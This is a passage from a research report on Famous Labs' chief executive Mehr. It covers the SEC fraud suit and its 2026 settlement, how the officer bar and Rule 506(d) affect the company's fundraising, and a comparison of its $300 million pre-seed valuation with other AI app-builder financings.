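The largest sum was about $16.1 million, which the SEC said the defendants had taken from investors' funds for Lopez's and Mehr's personal use. The SEC's notice does not list separate amounts for the two men.

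### Mehr's defence and the settlement

Web searches found no formal answer from Mehr to the complaint. The only account of his defence is a second-hand one in TBPN Digest, whose headline misstates the size of the alleged fraud by $10 million. His lawyer reportedly said that Mehr had believed in the business, invested more than $5 million of his own money and lost heavily when economic conditions worsened after the pandemic.

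These points are mainly relevant to intent. For some of its charges, including those under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC had to prove that Mehr knew he was misleading investors or was reckless about it. Having $5 million of his own money at risk would be some evidence that he acted in good faith. It would be a weaker defense against the allegation about personal spending, because managers who believe in a business still aren't entitled to spend investors' money on themselves.

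By February 2026 the two sides were negotiating a settlement. They told the court that the talks were "active and detailed" and asked it to leave the case administratively closed, meaning inactive but unresolved (Hilton, 2026, *SEC in ‘active and detailed’ settlement talks with accused scammer Tai Lopez*). According to a status report of 30 June, Mehr and Burkenroad had agreed "on all the core terms" (Hilton, 2026, *SEC nears settlement with accused scammer Tai Lopez*), but one issue with Lopez was still open.

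Judge Rodolfo Ruiz approved the settlements on 25 November 2026. Claims Journal's *Would-Be RadioShack Revivers Settle SEC Fraud Suit Allegations* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, gives the terms. Mehr will pay $1.2 million in a civil penalty, interest and disgorgement (giving up profits tied to the alleged conduct). Lopez will pay $5.2 million and Burkenroad $200,000. None of them admitted the SEC's claims. All three accepted a bar on serving as company officers or directors, which they can apply to have lifted after two years.

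Reports give different totals. The three payments add up to $6.6 million, which matches the headline of James (2026), *Former RadioShack owners ordered to pay SEC over $6.6M*, but the Bloomberg story gives "more than $6.8 million". Rounding cannot explain the gap, because the total would be below $6.8 million even if each payment had been rounded down as far as possible. If the higher total is right, at least one of the three figures is too low, possibly Mehr's. The judgments would show which total is right, but web searches did not find them.

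The gap between the $1.2 million and the $16.1 million in the complaint is not strong evidence that the SEC's case against Mehr had weaknesses. Settling spares both sides the cost and risk of a trial, and the SEC may take into account what a defendant can afford. During the talks, the parties said they needed time to analyse "detailed financial information", without saying what it was.

The settlement ended only the SEC's civil case. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FBI was running a criminal investigation, according to Newser's *YouTuber Allegedly Recruited Hundreds Into Ponzi Scheme* (2026). Web searches found no criminal charges against Mehr and no report on whether the investigation is still open.

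### Whether Mehr can still run Famous Labs

The bar probably doesn't require Mehr to leave Famous Labs. Federal law lets a court bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a company that has securities registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. Most such companies are listed on a stock exchange. Famous Labs is private and, as far as is known, has no registered securities and doesn't have to file those reports.

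Judgments against other people follow the same pattern. One on the SEC's website bars a defendant from serving at companies with securities registered under Section 12 of the Exchange Act. In another, from the same Florida court as Mehr's case, the judge cited Section 21(d)(2) of the Exchange Act and Section 20(e) of the Securities Act, which authorise these bars (SEC, 2025). Mehr could have agreed to a broader bar, but only the judgment in his case would show whether he did.

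Under the usual wording of an officer-and-director bar, Mehr can stay on as chief executive while Famous Labs remains private. The company could not go public with him as an officer or director unless he first had the bar lifted. He can't apply to lift it until about November 2028, and it stays in place unless he applies successfully. If a listed company bought Famous Labs, he could work for the new owner, but not as one of its officers or directors.

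A private company can also come under the SEC's reporting rules without listing its shares, generally once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of one class of shares or 500 holders who are not accredited investors. Famous Labs has named only one outside investor, so it is unlikely to be close to either number.

The January 2026 funding release is the latest source found for Mehr's position at the company. No announcement of his departure was found, nor any confirmation since the settlement that he is still chief executive.

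### The effect on future fundraising

The settlement may matter more when Famous Labs next sells shares. Rule 506(d) of Regulation D, the "bad actor" rule, bars a company from using the Rule 506 exemption for private sales if certain people connected with it have a disqualifying event on their record. These people include directors, executive officers, anyone with at least 20% of the votes, and promoters, including founders who are still involved.

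A court injunction is one such event if it forbids misconduct in connection with buying or selling securities. It disqualifies the company for five years from the date of the order, but only if it is still in force when the company sells the shares. A permanent injunction therefore no longer disqualifies the company after five years, although the person must still obey it.

The SEC asked for a permanent injunction against Mehr, and settled fraud cases usually include one, but the Bloomberg story mentions only the payments and the bar. The bar alone probably would not trigger Rule 506(d), because it restricts which offices he can hold, not how he buys or sells securities. If the judgment includes an injunction, Famous Labs most likely cannot use Rule 506 until late November 2031 as long as Mehr remains in charge.

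The SEC can waive the disqualification for good cause, and the court can advise in writing that it should not apply. The Bloomberg story mentions neither a waiver nor such advice. Resigning as chief executive would not lift the disqualification if Mehr stayed on the board, kept 20% of the votes or remained involved as a founder.

Famous Labs could also sell shares under the Securities Act's general exemption for private sales, which has no bad actor rule. But unlike Rule 506, the general exemption doesn't spare a company from registering the sale with individual states, so Famous Labs would have to satisfy the rules of every state where it had a buyer. That would be manageable with two or three venture firms but a serious obstacle with hundreds of small investors.

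None of this applied to the January round, because a pending complaint does not trigger Rule 506(d) and a later injunction does not undo an earlier sale. The same would be true of the seed round that one database dates to April 2026, if it took place.

### What the suit meant for investors in January 2026

The suit was four months old when Famous Labs announced its funding. The company did not mention it in the release and had no general duty to. But when a company sells shares, securities law forbids it to leave out an important fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. Lawyers normally advise companies to disclose facts such as a pending fraud suit against the chief executive.

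No public record shows what Famous Labs told Impellent. Impellent would almost certainly have found the suit if it looked up Mehr's name, since national outlets had covered it, including CBS News in *Buyers of Radio Shack, Pier 1 Imports and other brands accused*. Nobody yet knew how the case would end, so Impellent had to allow for a long trial, a larger penalty or a bar that could never be lifted. Investors usually respond to such risks by paying a lower price, asking for extra protections or investing less. We can't tell whether Impellent did any of these because the size and terms of its investment are undisclosed.

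The suit is a good reason to want audited accounts from Famous Labs. The SEC accused Mehr of misleading investors about finances they could not check, and outsiders cannot check the $32 million run rate either. But he has not admitted the accusation and no court has found it true, so it is weaker evidence than a verdict would be.

The two situations also differ. The SEC's quoted examples concern profits and cash flow, and the agency accepted that some of REV's brands had sales. Famous Labs has claimed revenue but has said nothing about profit. REV raised money from hundreds of individuals, while Famous Labs' only known investor is a venture firm that could have asked to see bank records. The alleged misconduct took place between 2020 and 2022, before Famous Labs existed, so even a full trial would not have tested Famous Labs' revenue figure.

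## How the price compares with other AI financings

Famous Labs' $300 million valuation was extraordinarily high for a pre-seed round, but relative to its $32 million revenue run rate, it was lower than the valuations of several better-known AI companies. Revenue is the more useful basis for comparison because by January 2026 Famous Labs had little in common with most companies raising pre-seed money.

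### Other pre-seed rounds

Carta keeps ownership records for start-ups, so it has some of the best data on pre-seed prices. Its *State of Pre-Seed* review of 2025 covers 50,316 SAFEs and convertible notes (loans that turn into shares), through which US start-ups raised $10.4 billion. The median valuation cap on the most common type of SAFE was about $10 million in rounds of $250,000 to $1 million, and about $15 million in rounds of $1 million to $2.5 million. Famous Labs' $300 million valuation was 20 to 30 times those caps.

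Larger deals carry higher caps, and Famous Labs may have raised a large sum. On SAFEs above $2.5 million, the median cap was $35 million in the second quarter of 2026 and the 75th percentile was close to $60 million, according to Carta's *In the pre-seed market, valuation caps on new SAFEs keep getting bigger* (2026). Only about a tenth of these large SAFEs have caps above $100 million, a level that Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026) calls "shocking". Famous Labs announced a $300 million valuation in January, and caps were still rising in the spring.

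Carta says a company and its investors usually set a cap slightly above what they think the company is worth, so caps and valuations are close enough to compare. Carta also found that 93% of pre-seed rounds in the second quarter of 2026 were SAFEs. That makes a SAFE more likely in Famous Labs' case too, though a company with millions of dollars in monthly revenue is not typical of that sample.

With a $10 million cap, Impellent's preferred investment of $500,000 would buy at least 5% of a company, about 30 times the stake it would buy at a $300 million valuation.

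Famous Labs' $300 million valuation is high even for later stages. Carta's median post-money valuations in the last quarter of 2025 were $24 million at seed and $78.7 million at Series A, the stage after seed, according to *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026). The median at Series B, the next stage, was $191 million in the first half of 2026, according to *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026), which covers only software companies. The typical Series B company raised $25 million.

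These stages describe the order in which a company raises money, but they usually also reflect its progress, because most start-ups need outside money to build a product and find customers. Famous Labs seems to have reached $2.7 million in monthly revenue before its first announced round. A company that had raised money along the way would probably have called the same deal a Series B. The pre-seed label made the deal more newsworthy, since a Series B at a $300 million valuation would have been fairly ordinary.

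### First rounds priced on the founders

A few AI start-ups with no revenue have raised their first money at valuations of $300 million or far more. Elorian, which is building AI that is better at interpreting images, is the closest match on price. Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026) reported on 9 April that Elorian had $55 million in funding and a $300 million valuation. Its co-founder Andrew Dai had spent more than a decade at Google DeepMind.

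The pre-seed label comes from a July TechCrunch interview listed in AInauten News' *How a former DeepMind researcher raised at a $300M pre-seed valuation* (2026), whose headline adds that Elorian had not yet launched a product. Dai wanted investors who understood that a company building models from scratch may go without revenue for a time, according to Recall's *How Elorian AI pulled off a $300M pre-seed valuation with Andrew Dai* (2026), a machine-made summary of the interview. Elorian's investors bought between 15% and 18% of the company, depending on whether the valuation included their money. They invested a substantial sum, but nobody outside Famous Labs' round knows how much its investors put in.

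Other research labs have raised much more:

- Flapping Airplanes, which is looking for ways to train AI with less data, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, citing Bloomberg, wrote that it had no product and that its valuation had quadrupled since a $180 million seed round in January. The January price was therefore about $1.5 billion.
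- Ineffable Intelligence raised a $1.1 billion seed round at $5.1 billion in April, also with no product, as The Deep Dive (2026) reported. Its founder, David Silver, led the DeepMind team behind the Go program AlphaGo.
- Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, raised $200 million at $1 billion in June, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026).

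These rounds show that a company can be valued at $300 million in its first financing, but they are a poor guide to what Famous Labs was worth. Investors in those rounds were paying for scientists with rare track records and a small chance of an enormous breakthrough. Famous Labs sells finished applications to people who want a website or a video, and it justified its valuation by its customers and revenue.

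### What investors paid for revenue

The $300 million valuation is about 9.4 times Famous Labs' revenue of $32 million. The table compares this multiple with those of four other companies that sell AI tools for building software.

| Company | Date of round | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | December 2025 | $6.6 billion | $250 million (estimate) | 26 |
| Emergent | January 2026 | About $300 million | More than $50 million | At most about 6 |
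| Famous Labs | January 2026 | $300 million | $32 million | 9.4 |
| Replit | March 2026 | $9 billion | $300–525 million (estimates) | 17–30 |
| Lovable | August 2026 | $13.3 billion | Nearly $600 million | About 22 |
| Cognition | December 2026 | $78 billion | More than $1.4 billion | At most about 56 |

Cognition makes Devin, an AI agent that writes software for engineering teams at companies such as Nvidia and Citigroup. Its figures come from *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), which again cites Bloomberg. Of the companies in the table, it is the least similar to Famous Labs, because its customers are large organisations and its run rate had grown from $900 million in September.

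Lovable and Replit are direct rivals of Famous.ai. *'Still day zero'* (Dina, 2026) reports both of Lovable's valuations and its August revenue, and Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) confirms the later valuation. Lovable's run rate passed $600 million the next month, according to *Svenska AI-raketen passerar 600 miljoner dollar* (Colliander, 2026), which cites TechCrunch.

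Replit's valuation comes from SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). The company did not disclose its revenue at the time (Bacudo, 2026, *Replit raises USD $400m, hits USD $9bn AI valuation*), so the table uses estimates from Sacra, which researches private companies. *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026) puts Replit's annualised revenue at $300 million at the end of 2025 and $525 million in April 2026. The March figure was presumably between the two. Lovable's $250 million also comes from Sacra.

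Emergent is the best comparison. It sells an app builder to people who mostly can't code, and it announced its round on 20 January, the day before Famous Labs. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Emergent triples valuation in $70M funding round* (2026) gives a valuation of about $300 million and recurring revenue above $50 million a year. Famous Labs announced the same valuation on less than two-thirds of the revenue. It would have been worth at most about $190 million at Emergent's revenue multiple and about $845 million at Lovable's December multiple.

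Emergent also disclosed much more. It named its lead investors, Khosla Ventures and SoftBank Vision Fund 2, and said it had more than 5 million users and expected its revenue to double by April. Sacra later counted 150,000 paying customers and $100 million in recurring revenue, or about $667 a year from each customer. If Famous Labs earned the same average, it would need about 48,000 paying customers to reach its $32 million in annual revenue. One in 40 of Emergent's sign-ups paid, and at that rate Famous Labs would need about 1.9 million sign-ups.

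Growth probably explains much of the spread in the table, since investors are paying for future sales. A $300 million price is 9.4 times a $32 million run rate, but it would be about three times the new run rate if revenue tripled in a year. Replit passed $32 million in February 2025 and reached $144 million by July, according to The Information's *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents* (2025). Famous Labs' growth rate is unknown.

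### Why the multiple might be low

The favourable explanation is that Impellent and Famous Labs agreed a cautious price for real revenue. Lovable was almost eight times Famous Labs' size in December 2025 and had grown about 35-fold in a year by Sacra's estimate. A smaller company with a shorter record should be valued at less per dollar of sales, especially with an SEC suit pending against its chief executive.

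Investors had several reasons to doubt that an app builder's revenue would last or turn into profit, and those doubts may also have lowered the price.

App builders lose customers easily. Eric Simons, chief executive of the app builder Bolt, told Asplund in early 2026 (*Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding*) that Bolt attracted hundreds of thousands of customers at its launch, but people building personal projects left so quickly that the company turned to business customers instead. He said the cost of switching between app builders was "zero". Simons has an interest in making the consumer market sound unattractive, because Bolt had moved away from it, but he was also describing customer losses at his own company.

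dev.ua's *Is the Vibe coding hype over?* cites Barclays data showing that visits to several of these sites fell during 2025, by 40% at Lovable, 64% at Vercel's v0 and 27% at Bolt. Lovable's revenue still grew. It reported $100 million in recurring revenue that June and had about $250 million by December. Probably either many of the lost visitors had never paid, or Lovable gained subscribers faster than it lost them. Falling traffic at an app builder is therefore weak evidence that its revenue is about to fall.

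Customers are more likely to stay once they depend on something they have built. Sacra's *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* found that putting internal apps into use predicted whether customers stayed with Replit. Replit supplies the login system and storage itself, while Famous.ai puts both in the customer's own Supabase account and lets anyone export the code. This is good for customers but makes it easier for them to leave. Famous.ai's hosting may still keep those who lack the skills to move an app elsewhere.

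App builders can have thin gross margins. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for an app builder include hosting and fees for the AI models that write the code. The Information reported that Replit's gross margin ranged from negative 14% to 36% during 2025. At the low end, Replit spent $1.14 to deliver each dollar of sales, before paying for most of its staff or any advertising.

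Bolt reported a gross margin of nearly 70%. Simons credited technology that runs customers' projects in their own browsers, so Bolt doesn't have to rent servers for them. On revenue of $32 million, a 70% margin would give Famous Labs a gross profit of $22.4 million, and the $300 million valuation would be 13 times that. At Replit's best margin for 2025, gross profit would be $11.5 million and the valuation 26 times that. At negative 14%, Famous Labs would lose $4.5 million before its other expenses. Famous Labs has not disclosed its own margin, and SuperCool's costs for making video and music may differ from those of an app builder.

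**Famous Labs' rivals are large and well funded.** Lovable raised $400 million in August, more than Famous Labs' valuation. Its users had started more than 60 million projects by then, compared with 130,000 on Famous.ai in its first 90 days. Established software firms are competing too. Simons said the website company Wix was spending heavily to advertise its app builder, Base44, and the design company Figma was including an app builder with every licence.

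**The announced run rate may overstate recurring revenue.** An investor might have judged that only $15 million of it would recur and valued the company at 20 times that amount, or $300 million. Measured against the announced $32 million, the multiple would look low, even though the investor had paid about as much per dollar of dependable revenue as Lovable's investors did. Such a gap could arise if, for example, the company counted prepaid plans in full.

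The public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The low multiple is also weak evidence of either a bargain or a problem, because the best comparison has an even lower one.

In July, Emergent raised $130 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, five times what it was in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *Emergent emerges as the latest AI unicorn after raising $130M in funding* (2026). The new valuation was 15 times the $100 million in recurring revenue that Sacra had recorded, though the multiple would be lower if revenue had risen since. Investors were evidently willing to pay more for an app builder that kept growing. Famous Labs has no known later round at a higher price.

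### How far the comparison can be trusted

The usual multiple for app builders was probably lower than the table suggests, because start-ups tend to announce rounds that make them look successful and journalists prefer to cover the big ones. An app builder that raised money at three times revenue, or failed to raise any, would probably not have made the news. Famous Labs' multiple of 9.4 would look less cheap against that lower figure.

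The revenue figures are also not all of the same type. Emergent reported recurring revenue, Famous Labs and Cognition reported run rates, and two entries use an outside firm's estimates. Revenue is also growing so fast that using a figure from a month or two earlier or later can change the multiple a great deal. Replit's multiple could be 17 or 30 depending only on the date of the revenue figure.

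Headline valuations can also overstate what a company is worth. New investors usually receive preferred shares, which often entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company is sold. If investors put in $20 million at $300 million post-money and the company later sold for $100 million, a 6.7% stake in ordinary shares would be worth $6.7 million, but investors with this protection would recover the full $20 million. They can accept a higher price in return for the protection, but the company's ordinary shares are then worth less than the headline valuation implies.

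Some rounds also have more than one price. If an investor puts in $5 million at a $100 million valuation and another $5 million at $300 million, the company can announce the higher figure, though the average price per share implies a valuation of about $150 million. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* described a three-part round at Gimlet Labs, which had announced a valuation of about $3 billion in September 2026. Nothing public suggests that Famous Labs' round had several prices, but its terms are undisclosed.

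AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. By 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, was about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Private valuations often follow listed ones down after a delay, so Famous Labs might struggle to get 9.4 times revenue now, even if the price was reasonable in January. The decline had not reached every private company, as Cognition's $78 billion round came a month after that drop. The rounds at Lovable in December 2025 and at Emergent in the same week as Famous Labs' round are better guides to the January price than anything from the autumn.
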